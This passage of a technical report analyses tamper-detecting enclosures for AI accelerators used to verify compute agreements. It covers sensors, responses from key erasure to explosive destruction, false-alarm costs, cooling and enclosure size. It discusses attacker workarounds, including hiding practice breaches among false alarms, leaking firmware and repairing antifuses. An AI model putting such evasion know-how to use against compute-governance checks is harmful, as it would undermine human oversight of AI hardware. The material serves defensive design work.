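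In the first tests, a robot lowered metal needles into an empty aluminium box through a grid of holes in the lid. A needle 0.3 mm thick had a noticeable effect once it was about 10 mm inside, and the system could reliably detect even a 0.1 mm needle once it was 16 mm deep. Detection is easier in an empty box because signals bounce around for a long time and pass the needle repeatedly. In a real server, the signals died away about 19 times faster.

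For the harder test, the researchers left a Dell server running for ten days and alternated its processors between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours. The robot inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm, almost half the height of the case. Heat and fans also changed the signal, so the researchers first took 300 readings of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set just high enough to avoid false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

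A needle could enter at 170 positions, and the antennas covered only those 117 well. Protecting the rest would have required more antennas. Radio sensing is also weak within about a quarter of a wavelength of a case's walls, which is roughly 8 mm at 9 GHz and more at lower frequencies.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers set the threshold using ordinary readings from the same experiment. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a server that raised one false alarm a month would have a 72 per cent chance of raising none in ten days, yet 100,000 such servers would raise more than 3,000 false alarms a day.

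The prototype is also slow. One measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap radios. The prototype averaged ten consecutive measurements, so a complete reading would take about 2.5 or 7 seconds, respectively. Staat and colleagues did not try to make it fast, and they expect that further engineering could shorten the delay.

A follow-up, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), adds a panel whose elements can change how they reflect radio waves, so the system can measure the same case under many patterns of echoes. The experiment used a desktop computer case with 250 holes and a 0.3 mm needle that reached 20 mm inside. The system missed none of the insertions with 7 GHz of bandwidth, but it missed 77.2 per cent with 20 MHz, the width of a basic Wi-Fi channel, and the panel in one fixed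 setting.

The panel helped most when there were moving parts. A running fan raised the false-alarm rate to 83 per cent, and tuning the panel cut it to 2.4 per cent, although the system then missed 20 per cent of the insertions. Even at 2.4 per cent, a device taking one reading a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day. Radio sensing could be a useful second layer around a mesh, but these results don't support letting it destroy an accelerator on its own.

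### A mesh that moves

In *Can't Touch This* (2021), Götte and Scheuermann proposed protecting a hardware security module by spinning the mesh around it. A fixed mesh has to be very fine because an intruder can work on one spot for hours, but a coarser mesh may be enough if it keeps moving. Staat and colleagues report that this "inertial" design spins at more than 500 revolutions a minute. At 500, each point on the mesh returns to the same place every 120 milliseconds, and the mesh would hit any tool in its path.

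The intruder would therefore want to stop the rotation. An accelerometer on the moving part can detect this. It measures an acceleration of *a* = ω²*r*, where ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. At 500 revolutions a minute and a radius of 10 cm, this is about 28 times the acceleration of gravity. Because ω is squared, slowing the mesh by 10 per cent would reduce the reading by 19 per cent, far more than a small disturbance would. Vibration, worn bearings or a failing motor could still cause false alarms.

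The design is harder to apply to AI hardware because the hardware is larger. A mesh that rotated around the long axis of the Dell server would need a radius of at least 23 cm, and its outermost parts would experience about 64 times the acceleration of gravity. Its motor would also have to run constantly, even in storage. The design is better suited to a small module that protects keys than to a box full of accelerators.

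### Light, temperature, voltage and radiation

Some attacks don't require a hole that a mesh would detect, and others begin after an intruder has got past the mesh. Enclosures therefore include sensors for conditions that should not occur inside a closed box. IBM's module has a light sensor, for example, because its interior is normally dark. Petrie and Aarne also list sensors for temperature, voltage glitches, lasers and radiation.

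Temperature matters because memory chips can keep their contents for longer when they are very cold, which could interfere with erasure. A sudden change in voltage can cause a processor to skip a step or make an error, perhaps during a security check. Radiation might mean that someone is X-raying the enclosure or trying to disturb its memory.

Each of these sensors has a permitted range, and the width of that range largely determines the rate of false alarms. HP had versions of its Atalla module certified at levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140-2, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find between them is that the level 4 version also erases its keys when the temperature leaves the permitted range. IBM specifies its 4765 for 10 °C to 35 °C, which suits an air-conditioned machine room but not an unheated truck in winter. An X-ray scanner at customs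 could similarly set off a radiation sensor.

For sealed AI hardware, the temperature range would also have to allow for the heat of the accelerators and a cooling failure, or the owner could lose the whole machine to an ordinary breakdown. Comparing readings from several sensors would help distinguish a breakdown from a break-in, since a failed pump warms everything in the box but should not cut a track in the mesh.

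### With the power off

An accelerator may spend weeks in warehouses and trucks before anyone switches it on, and its owner can unplug it at any time. Most certified enclosures therefore run their sensors from a battery. The device keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power, so it can erase them quickly. The manufacturer has to arm the system at the factory and keep it running throughout delivery. According to Immler and colleagues, such modules typically travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

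The owner then has to maintain the battery. HP's module uses ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card. If the power runs out, the keys disappear and nobody can be sure the enclosure is still intact. Radio sensing has the same problem, and Staat and colleagues would treat even a temporary loss of power as a possible break-in. In a stand-alone enclosure, a flat battery could therefore have the same consequences as an attack.

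A PUF cover can be stored for years without a battery because its key comes from the shape of its tracks. If someone damages the cover during storage, the device cannot rebuild the key at the next start-up, which reveals the damage. But an unpowered cover can't react during an attack, so an intruder has unlimited time to study and repair it, whereas a battery-backed mesh monitors for intrusion continuously. Losing the key also doesn't stop the accelerator from computing unless its designers made it depend on that key.

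PUFs are also slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving a key can take seconds, far longer than active sensing needs. The cover built by Immler and colleagues is faster, taking 384 milliseconds to measure at start-up, and an earlier optical design took 620 to 930 milliseconds. Even so, a device that relied only on rebuilding its key would give an intruder useful time, so the cover switches to its faster scans once the key is in use. The device also needs a small internal power reserve so that it can still erase its secrets if the intruder cuts the power.

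Adding a battery to a PUF cover would combine the strengths of both, but precise measurement uses a lot of energy. The prototype's measuring circuit draws 0.6 watts, which comes to 14 watt-hours a day, about the capacity of a phone battery. Scanning for 38 milliseconds each second and switching off completely in between would use about 200 watt-hours a year, but an intruder would have almost a second between scans. A practical design might use the battery to run a simple check for broken tracks, and measure capacitance only when the machine has power.

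Ageing is a harder problem for an enclosure that works without external monitoring. Immler and colleagues suggest registering a device again in the field if its cover drifts too far from the original readings. That is reasonable if the owner wants the device to be secure, but an owner who wants to break a rule could open the enclosure, repair it roughly and register the damaged cover as the new reference. Staat and colleagues similarly warn that gradually updating the radio reference could create new opportunities for attack. Without a trusted visitor to approve a new reference, the sensors have to stay accurate for as long as the hardware is in use.

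### A shield on the chip itself

Engineers can also place sensors directly on a chip. Large chips usually sit face down in their package, so the back of the silicon is easier to reach. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an attacker can observe the circuits from behind with optical instruments.

AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), a February security bulletin, responds to academic researchers who showed that an attack of this kind could recover decrypted configuration data from the company's 7-series chips. AMD said that attacks from the back were outside the threat model for those chips and advised customers to keep their systems closed. In September, AMD recommended tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures where the risk of physical attack is high, in a second bulletin titled *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026).

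AMD's Versal TR ("tamper-resistant") devices, announced on 12 November 2026, have a second piece of silicon bonded to the entire back of the main one, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. This second piece contains sensors that detect physical attacks, and the device will not start if someone has removed or tampered with the piece. An additional detector monitors for voltage glitches, including ones that hit two supply lines at once. AMD did not publish a detection threshold or false-alarm rate with the announcement.

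The first samples are due in the second half of 2027, and production should begin in the first half of 2028. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the target customers are in defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. These are adaptive chips, meaning customers can reconfigure some of the circuits after manufacture, not data-centre accelerators. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations a second, less than a fifth of the H100's peak.

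A Versal TR device might suit the guarantee processor, which has to be secure but does not need an accelerator's speed. The same shield would be harder to put on a large accelerator, which gives off hundreds of watts of heat, mostly through the back of the chip, where the sensors would sit. The shield would also leave the connections to other chips exposed. Petrie and Aarne think chip-level protection has the advantage of giving an attacker a smaller area to work on, but that a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface.

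## What should happen to the chip when tampering is detected?

The right response depends on what the enclosure protects. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes erasing the secrets by default, with the option of permanently disabling the accelerator. Harsher responses protect more but make false alarms more damaging.

### Erasing the keys

Zeroisation is the mildest response and the one with the longest record in commercial products. IBM's 4769, a plug-in hardware security module, leaves the factory with a device key in battery-backed memory. The card signs test messages with this key to show that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual that if "tampering or accident" sets off any sensor, the card erases everything in its protected memory, including the key, and never works again. Removing the batteries has the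 same effect. Owners must keep a stored card between 1 °C and 60 °C to protect the key.

A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it can be erased quickly, and any amount of data encrypted under it is unreadable without it. Data in use is harder to protect because a model's weights may sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs. Overwriting the 80 gigabytes on an H100 would take at least 27 milliseconds at the memory's full speed of about 3 terabytes a second, and the accelerator would have to keep working throughout.

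Permanent keys are another difficulty. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the protection of model weights, suggests giving each accelerator an identity key in e-fuses, tiny links that the manufacturer sets once. Cutting the power does not erase such a key, so the enclosure would need a separate way to destroy it. A new enclosure around existing accelerators could easily hold and erase its own keys, but erasing the keys already in the chips would probably require the manufacturer's help.

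Zeroisation suits an enclosure meant mainly to guard a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses a sealed module containing effectively a full GPU, which would only run a finished model and never release it. The agenda includes zeroisation among the module's defences, along with active intrusion detection and a hardened housing. It also warns that the scope of FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic hardware, did not explicitly include nation-state attackers.

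Erasing secrets is not enough to enforce a rule on computation. IBM's card will not operate without its key, but an accelerator's multiplication circuits do not need one. An overt adversary could accept the loss of every secret inside the enclosure and move the accelerators to ordinary servers.

### Locking up the firmware

Designers could close this gap by making the accelerator depend on something that only the intact enclosure can unlock. Petrie and Aarne consider using a physically unclonable function in the enclosure wall. The device would store the accelerator's firmware (the low-level software it needs to run) encrypted with a key derived from the wall, so the accelerator would not start if someone had drilled through the enclosure.

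This response needs no battery or stored energy, and it cannot injure anyone. Its weakness is that every accelerator of the same model can run the same firmware. A fleet of 100,000 enclosures would have 100,000 different keys, all protecting copies of the same file. An attacker who obtained a single decrypted copy could load it onto every accelerator in the fleet, whatever had happened to the enclosures. Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak such a copy.

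Even trustworthy staff would find it hard to keep the firmware secret for long. Suppose 500 people have access to it and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent in the first year (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) and 92 per cent over five years.

Signature checks would not help much. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators to reject firmware the manufacturer has not signed, which keeps out altered versions, but a leaked copy of the official firmware could still carry its valid signature.

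The lock could instead protect tuning values, the settings that make a particular chip work properly. If these differ from chip to chip, one leaked set would not unlock other chips. But an attacker who obtained the tuning procedure could work out new values for each chip.

Adding a firmware lock to existing accelerators would require the manufacturer's cooperation, since only the manufacturer can sign the modified firmware. Owners could also avoid the lock if they already had an unlocked version that their chips would still accept.

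### Disabling the chip electrically

An electrical response changes the accelerator's hardware, so no leaked file can restore it. Petrie and colleagues propose spreading thousands or millions of one-time memory bits through the chip and designing components such as the multiplication circuits to stop working once these bits are set. They favour antifuses, which start disconnected and connect permanently when switched.

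Antifuses have to be designed into the chip, so this method cannot be added to existing accelerators. The damage also might not be permanent. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether an automated focused ion beam could quickly repair the antifuses. If it could, the repair time would depend heavily on the number of bits. At one minute per repair, with every bit needing repair, a chip with 1,000 bits would take about 17 hours, and 10,000 such chips would take 19 machine-years. With a million bits per chip, repairing 10,000 chips would take 19,000 machine-years.

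For existing accelerators, Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would release a damaging surge of voltage into critical parts of the chip. This needs only fairly simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip. They report no tests of how completely a surge would disable a modern accelerator. The capacitors would also have to stay charged while the machine was in storage or unplugged, because otherwise an attacker could wait for them to drain.

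A University of Vermont team has presented a laboratory method for making chips that destroy themselves when compromised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reveal chips that commit 'circuit suicide'*. The method uses a physically unclonable function, which also helps to identify counterfeits.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes the opposite approach, keeping the chip disabled unless it has permission to run. Each of the chip's thousands of security blocks starts with a usage allowance of zero when the power comes on, and enables the circuits around it only after receiving a valid licence. An attacker gains nothing by cutting the power, and a chip that stops by mistake can start again. However, like FlexHEG's expiring licences, this approach requires regular outside contact.

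*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates chips that lose their capabilities when opened as moderately feasible, within one to five years. It adds that some approaches may work on existing chips if someone has temporary physical access to them.

### Destroying the chip

Physically destroying an accelerator leaves the least doubt about whether it could work again. It may also prevent an intruder from studying the chip's design. Petrie and colleagues consider packaging the chip with a reactive material that would destroy it with intense heat. This would not require a new chip design, but it could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard. Petrie and Aarne call it the more experimental approach.

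Mehmet Sencan, a hardware engineer, tested small explosive charges instead. He described the results in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. He argued that destruction gives a stronger guarantee than zeroisation and that his method was ready for immediate use. The eight trials, on an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, gave mixed results:

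| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Chip destroyed or shattered | 4 |
| Chip dislodged | 1 |
| Chip intact, or no destruction | 2 |
| Unclear or ineffective | 1 |

The write-up says the charges could "reliably" destroy critical components when properly positioned. The trials do not establish this, because they compared different arrangements and did not repeat the successful ones. Sencan would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that an arrangement works at least 99.9 per cent of the time. He also left the connection to a tamper sensor for future work, so the trials did not test a complete enclosure.

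How reliable the mechanism has to be depends on the claim it supports. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 working accelerators and cannot influence which ones survive. If the response destroys half of those opened, the attacker has to open 20,000. At 90 per cent reliability, the attacker has to open 100,000, and at 99.9 per cent, 10 million. Even an imperfect response can therefore make a large hidden training run much more expensive. It gives less protection against model theft, where one failure may be enough. The calculation also no longer holds if the attacker finds a way to make the response fail every time.

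Explosives also bring legal obligations. Sencan carried out the trials under federal, state and local permits, and licensed specialists handled the charges. A company using the method might need permits to store the devices, approval to ship them, trained staff to install and maintain them, and a way to dispose of old machines. The rules differ between countries, which would complicate a treaty that required identical hardware everywhere. Sencan suggests a sealed unit, certified as safe to handle and transport without a licence, but nobody had yet built or certified one. Its casing would have to protect bystanders even during a deliberate break-in.

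Petrie and colleagues prefer methods that create no significant new safety hazards. On that basis, electrical disablement is the better choice for future accelerators if the antifuses prove hard to repair. For existing accelerators, a voltage surge is worth testing before explosives.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 100,000 accelerators each have their own enclosure, and each enclosure raises an average of one false alarm per 1,000 years of operation. The expected number of false alarms is 100 a year. If each alarm permanently disables the chip, the owner loses 100 working accelerators a year, worth $3 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

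An owner could probably tolerate that loss, which would be about 0.5 per cent of the fleet over five years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept added costs of 1 to 2 per cent in typical circumstances, 5 per cent if regulation required it, and 20 per cent with strong support from leadership. Ordinary faults are also far more common. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which they cite, had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 H100s, or about 200 per 1,000 accelerator-years. Hardware caused most of the unexpected ones. But permanently disabling an accelerator is worse than interrupting a training run, which can resume.

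Losses grow quickly if one alarm affects many accelerators. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72. If each accelerator kept its own sensors but any alarm destroyed the whole rack, 100 false alarms a year would destroy 7,200 accelerators. Without replacements, about 30 per cent of the racks would be destroyed after five years. If each rack instead had a single set of sensors with the same false-alarm rate as one accelerator's sensors, the average loss would fall back to 100 accelerators a year, though each false alarm would still destroy 72. The rate would probably be higher, however, because a rack has a much larger surface to monitor.

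Extra sensors have a similar effect. Petrie and colleagues suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so an attacker cannot disable the system at a single point. With ten such sensors per enclosure, each raising one false alarm per 1,000 years, the fleet would lose 1,000 accelerators a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses, but an attacker would then have fewer sensors to defeat.

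The designer's main control is the alarm threshold. Let *t* be the threshold, *N* the number of enclosures, λ(*t*) the false alarms per enclosure each year, and *V* the value lost in each one. Let *a* be the number of break-in attempts a year, *m*(*t*) the chance of missing one, and *D* the damage that a missed one causes. The expected cost per year is

*N* λ(*t*) *V* + *a* *m*(*t*) *D*

A higher threshold reduces losses from false alarms but increases losses from missed attacks. The threshold is worth raising as long as the reduction is larger than the increase.

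The table below illustrates this for 100,000 enclosures that each take four readings a second. It assumes that the readings are independent, that they follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a break-in shifts them by 9σ.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per year | Chance that one reading misses the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 6σ | About 12,500 | 0.1% |
| 6.5σ | About 500 | 0.6% |
| 7σ | 16 | 2.3% |
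| 7.5σ | 0.4 | 6.7% |

Raising the threshold from 6.5σ to 7σ saves about 490 accelerators a year, worth $14.7 million, and adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of missing a break-in. With one attempted break-in a year and only one reading to catch it, the change pays off if a successful break-in would do less than about $890 million of damage. If recovering from a false alarm cost $300 instead of $30,000, that figure would fall to $8.9 million, so a milder response allows more sensitive detection.

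Real sensors produce large deviations more often than a bell curve predicts, and one disturbance can affect many readings in a row. Waiting for a second reading would filter out brief disturbances, but it would give the intruder another quarter of a second.

False alarms harm the owner, while a missed break-in may harm the other parties to an agreement. Owners will therefore want a higher detection threshold than Verifiers, and the parties would need to agree on one before anyone seals the enclosures.

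False alarms can also hide attempts at tampering. If a fleet normally has 100 false alarms a year, chance alone will often move the total up or down by ten. A Prover who used up ten enclosures practising an attack could report them as accidents, and the total would look normal.

Commercial security modules limit the damage by matching the response to the event. Thales' *Tamper Events*, the documentation for one of its modules, describes three levels of response. A slightly abnormal temperature or voltage produces a warning that clears itself. A more serious event, such as someone opening the chassis, halts the module until a security officer clears the alarm. The module keeps its contents by default in this case, but the owner can choose to have them deleted. A removed or exhausted battery always causes the module to delete its contents.

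A stand-alone enclosure could copy the first level by pausing the accelerator until the readings return to normal. The second level is harder to copy, because an owner acting as security officer could clear the alarm after a real break-in, and using an outside officer would make the enclosure depend on outside contact again. Even harmless pauses are risky, because they would let a patient attacker learn how close a tool can get before triggering the permanent response.

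### Why the trigger is self-contained

FlexHEG's designers ruled out a remote trigger because it would be a single target with enormous consequences. Anyone who stole it, or was entitled to use it, could destroy a country's AI hardware at once. A state that feared this would have good reason to refuse the enclosures. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia similarly objects that government-controlled switches are single points of failure.

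Letting the guarantee processor trigger the chip's destruction would be dangerous even if nobody deliberately sent a remote command to do so. The processor accepts software updates and handles data from other machines, so a faulty update or a successful hack could destroy every accelerator it controls. This power is also unnecessary, because the processor can enforce a rule by blocking work.

Remote destruction would also fail against the adversary it was meant for, because an openly hostile state would disconnect its chips first. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown locations that are shielded and disconnected from the internet. The command would mainly threaten owners who kept their chips online.

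Even with separate circuits, a hacker who took over a data centre's cooling system might overheat thousands of enclosures and set off their temperature sensors. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody be able to trigger the tamper response maliciously at scale. An enclosure could meet this requirement by pausing the accelerator if it detects only heat, and permanently disabling it only if it detects signs of physical entry, such as a broken mesh.

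A self-contained trigger is also difficult to correct. If the designers set the threshold badly, they cannot fix it remotely without creating a channel that an attacker might use. They would have to find these errors before deployment, by running many complete enclosures for long periods with the destructive part disconnected. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one per 1,000 years, they would need about 3,000 enclosure-years with no false alarms, for example 3,000 enclosures running for a year.

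## How can a sealed box be cooled, connected and repaired?

Engineers developed secure enclosures for small devices that stay fairly cool, exchange little data and seldom fail. A security module that draws all its power from a server's expansion slot can use at most 75 watts, and its owner can replace the whole card if it breaks. An AI accelerator can use more than 20 times as much power. It must also exchange data with dozens of others at very high speed, and accelerators fail often enough that technicians in a large data centre make repairs every day.

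### Getting the heat out

An H100 uses 700 watts and a chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack uses 1,200, according to *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025). TechRadar reports that Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, now in full production, are rated at up to 1,800 watts each. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holds 72 of them. The server maker Supermicro sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*.

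The rack is cooled by liquid instead of fans. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes a coolant of three parts water to one part propylene glycol, which enters at up to 45 °C, flows through metal cold plates on the chips and leaves at about 55 °C. Removing 227 kilowatts of heat with that 10-degree rise takes about 5.8 litres of coolant a second. Coolant this hot is a problem for existing enclosures. IBM specifies its 4765 module for surroundings of up to 35 °C. Immler and colleagues designed their mesh cover for up to 60 °C, so a sensor beside the outlet pipe would have only 5 degrees of margin.

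Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to get heat across a tamper-sensing wall. One is to run a thin barrier between each chip and its cold plate. This needs no opening for coolant, and technicians could service the whole cooling system without touching the enclosure. But all the heat has to pass through the barrier, which makes the chip hotter by *qt*/*k*, where *q* is the heat per unit of area, *t* is the barrier's thickness and *k* is its thermal conductivity.

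If a chip gives off 1,800 watts through 16 square centimetres of silicon, the heat flux is about 1.1 million watts per square metre. The cover built by Immler and colleagues is 0.24 mm thick. If half of that is plastic with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the chip would have to run about 450 °C hotter, which would destroy it. A silicon barrier 0.3 mm thick would add only about 3 °C, plus perhaps 5 to 10 °C for the extra layer of thermal paste. A barrier in this position therefore has to be a specially made part, like the sensor layer on AMD's Versal TR chips.

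For air-cooled machines, Petrie and Aarne suggest letting the air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. A radio sensor would monitor the foam's exact shape. The newest racks produce too much heat for this. Removing 227 kilowatts with air that warms by 10 degrees would take about 20 cubic metres of air a second. Even at 5 metres a second, that requires 4 square metres of opening, three times the area of the rack's front. The accelerators in a server with eight H100s give off 5.6 kilowatts and need an opening of only about 0.1 square metres. Foam might work for these older servers, but their fans could disturb the radio sensor, and dust would gradually change the shape it measures.

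Coolant pipes need much smaller holes. At 2 metres a second, the flow for a whole Rubin rack fits through a pipe 6 cm wide, so the wall needs two holes that size, for the inlet and outlet. A tool could still fit through, so Petrie and Aarne would span the pipe with a defensive layer that only liquid can pass through. The layer could clog, and the pumps would have to work harder to push coolant through it.

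A closed cooling loop needs no hole for coolant because the liquid stays inside the box. It passes its heat through a metal heat exchanger at the wall to the building's water on the other side. That water has to be cooler than the coolant, so with a gap of 5 degrees the building would have to supply it at 40 °C instead of 45 °C. Nvidia cites an industry estimate that running the chillers one degree warmer saves about 4 per cent of the cooling energy cost, so running them 5 degrees cooler would raise that cost by roughly a fifth. The pumps would also be inside the sealed box, where nobody could repair them or stop a leak.

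Many liquid-cooled data centres already have such an exchanger in the unit that distributes coolant to the racks. Enclosing this unit with the racks would avoid the second temperature step but require a larger enclosure.

Extra cooling hardware should be affordable. Morgan Stanley puts the cooling parts at $49,860 for a GB300 rack and $55,710 for a Rubin rack, according to TechRadar. Patel and Nishball put the price of the earlier GB200 rack at $3.1 million. Doubling the cost of the cooling parts for a sealed design would add less than 2 per cent to that price. For new racks, protected pipes and closed loops are more realistic than a barrier on the chip or openings for air.

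### What has to cross the wall

Coolant can stay inside the box, but data has to leave it whenever accelerators in different boxes work together. Someone could tap a cable outside the box, so the enclosure has to encrypt what it sends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte, 50 to encrypt the data and 25 to compute a code that reveals any alteration. This would use a fraction 75*B*/*C* of a chip's computing power, where *B* is the number of bytes that enter or leave the box per second and *C* is the number of operations the chip can perform per second.

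The table applies this formula to the H100 and Rubin. For Rubin, it uses Nvidia's published specifications, including 17.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second.

| Where the boundary runs | Main traffic across it | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | Memory | 3 TB/s, 11% | 19.2 TB/s, 8% |
| Around the chip and its memory | Direct links to other accelerators | 0.9 TB/s, 3% | 3 TB/s, 1.3% |
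| Around all directly linked accelerators | Wider network | 0.13 TB/s, 0.5% | 0.45 TB/s, 0.2% |

The percentages are only rough estimates of how much work encryption takes. In practice, dedicated circuits would do the encryption, and designers would worry mainly about the delay. The share of computing power needed for encryption has fallen since the H100 because computing power has grown faster than link bandwidth.

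Rubin racks already contain much of the hardware needed to encrypt connections. VentureBeat reports that the NVL72 version encrypts every bus across its GPUs, CPUs and direct links. The enclosure would still have to protect the keys from physical attack. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encryption could also help enforce a limit on how many accelerators work together, because an accelerator without the right key cannot read the others' data.

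Some switches complicate this scheme because they add up results from many accelerators as the data passes through, which they cannot do while the data is encrypted. Petrie and Aarne would let these switches decrypt the data, add it up and encrypt the result, so each one would need the same protection as an accelerator.

Power cables can leak information too. Harack and colleagues note that readings of a GPU's power use taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when confidential computing protects it. They consider aggregated readings far safer, so an enclosure could smooth its power draw with filters or a small energy store. Harack and colleagues also suggest a gap of at least a few feet between groups of accelerators and other equipment. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks to contain radio emissions from machines that hold protected models. This metal shielding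 could also serve as the closed case that a radio tamper sensor needs.

### From a single chip to a whole building

The best size for the enclosure depends on how the machines are built. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack. The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four accelerators on two boards, and nine trays of switches that connect all 72 accelerators directly. The table uses this layout, with approximate outer dimensions for the trays and the rack.

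| Enclosure | Accelerators lost per breach | Surface to defend | Traffic to encrypt | Adding it to existing machines | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Square centimetres | Direct links and network, sometimes memory | Hardest | Replace the chip |
| Board | 2 | Less than a tray | Direct links and network | Hard | Replace the board |
| Tray | 4 | 0.8 m² | Direct links and network | Moderate | Swap the tray |
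| Rack | 72 | 9 m² | Network | Fairly easy | Open the rack or live with the fault |
| Pod | Dozens to hundreds | One or more racks and their cabling | Traffic leaving the pod | Fairly easy | Open the pod or live with the fault |
| Data centre | Thousands or more | A building | Outside connections | Easiest | As normal, by staff inside the boundary |

Harack and colleagues use "pod" to mean a group of accelerators meant to work together on the same task. A 72-accelerator rack is a small pod.

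Petrie and Aarne argue that larger enclosures are quicker to design because they do not have to fit tightly around a particular chip. Trays and racks also come in standard sizes, so one enclosure could suit several generations of hardware. A chip-level enclosure takes longer to design, but the manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the chip. Getting through it would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and a second, outer enclosure could help keep those tools away.

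Every accelerator added to an enclosure makes a breach more valuable. The clandestine project described earlier could spend up to $100,000 per chip to unlock 10,000 chips. That allows up to $400,000 for each four-chip tray or $7.2 million for each 72-chip rack, and the project would need to open only 139 racks. To deter it, a rack enclosure would have to cost 72 times as much to break as a single-chip enclosure. However, a rack enclosure has less surface to protect than 18 separate tray enclosures, which total about 14 square metres.

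Reliability is a reason to seal each tray rather than the whole rack. Each accelerator in the GB300 rack has 18 direct links, so 72 links would cross the wall of every sealed tray, whereas a sealed rack would keep them all inside. But those links run through a copper backplane that Patel and Nishball found unreliable in August 2025, even after extensive testing before use. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 newer B200 accelerators over 55 days, reports five errors on direct links and only two cases of a GPU dropping out. Tray enclosures would leave the backplane where technicians can reach it, while a rack enclosure would seal it in. Since Rubin now encrypts the links, the tray looks like the better boundary, provided the switches have their own enclosures.

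Harack and colleagues propose putting a small data centre in a shipping container. Both sides would verify its contents at a shared facility, and the owner could then move it anywhere without revealing the location. This would suit a military, but the container would not be a stand-alone enclosure because it would have to stay in almost continuous digital contact with the Verifier. An enclosure the size of a building is in practice a monitored data centre, since staff have to go in and out.

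### Accelerators that fail inside

Suppose an owner permanently seals a rack of 72 accelerators, and 5 per cent of the working accelerators fail each year. On average, the rack loses 3.6 accelerators in the first year (72 × 0.05) and 13.4 over four years (72 × (1 − 0.95⁴)). The chance that none fails in the first year is 0.95⁷², or 2.5 per cent.

*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned compilation of published data, found no operator that directly reports how often it replaces GPUs, and inferred a rate of 2.5 to 6 per cent a year. The best recent measurements come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 31.6 per cent of these. If each server held eight GPUs, that is equivalent to 3.3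 per cent of the GPUs a year (0.0023 × 365 × 0.316 ÷ 8).

The replacement rate could be lower, because some GPUs recover after a restart. It could also be higher, because another 18 per cent of the interruptions came from devices on the servers' PCIe connections, and some of those devices were GPUs. Counting that whole 18 per cent would raise the rate to 5.2 per cent. The two dropouts in *From Detection to Recovery* correspond to 2.6 per cent a year, though two events are too few for a reliable estimate.

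The table shows what each rate would mean for a sealed rack. The last column gives the extra accelerators an owner would have to buy at the start to match the total computation of a fleet with no failures over four years.

| Yearly failure rate | Lost in first year | Lost over four years | Chance of no loss in first year | Extra accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (504 B200s) | 1.9 | 7.2 | 15% | 5.4% |
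| 3.3% (Meta) | 2.4 | 9.0 | 9% | 6.9% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 3.6 | 13.4 | 2.5% | 10.6% |

Sealing accounts for only part of this extra cost, because an owner who can open the rack also pays for replacement parts, directly or through a warranty.

Other evidence on failure rates is mixed. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those rates applied to compute trays, a sealed rack would lose four to eight of its 18 trays in the first year. However, the blogger Sean Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business as saying in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. But a server can stay in service for years because technicians keep replacing its parts, which a sealed box prevents.

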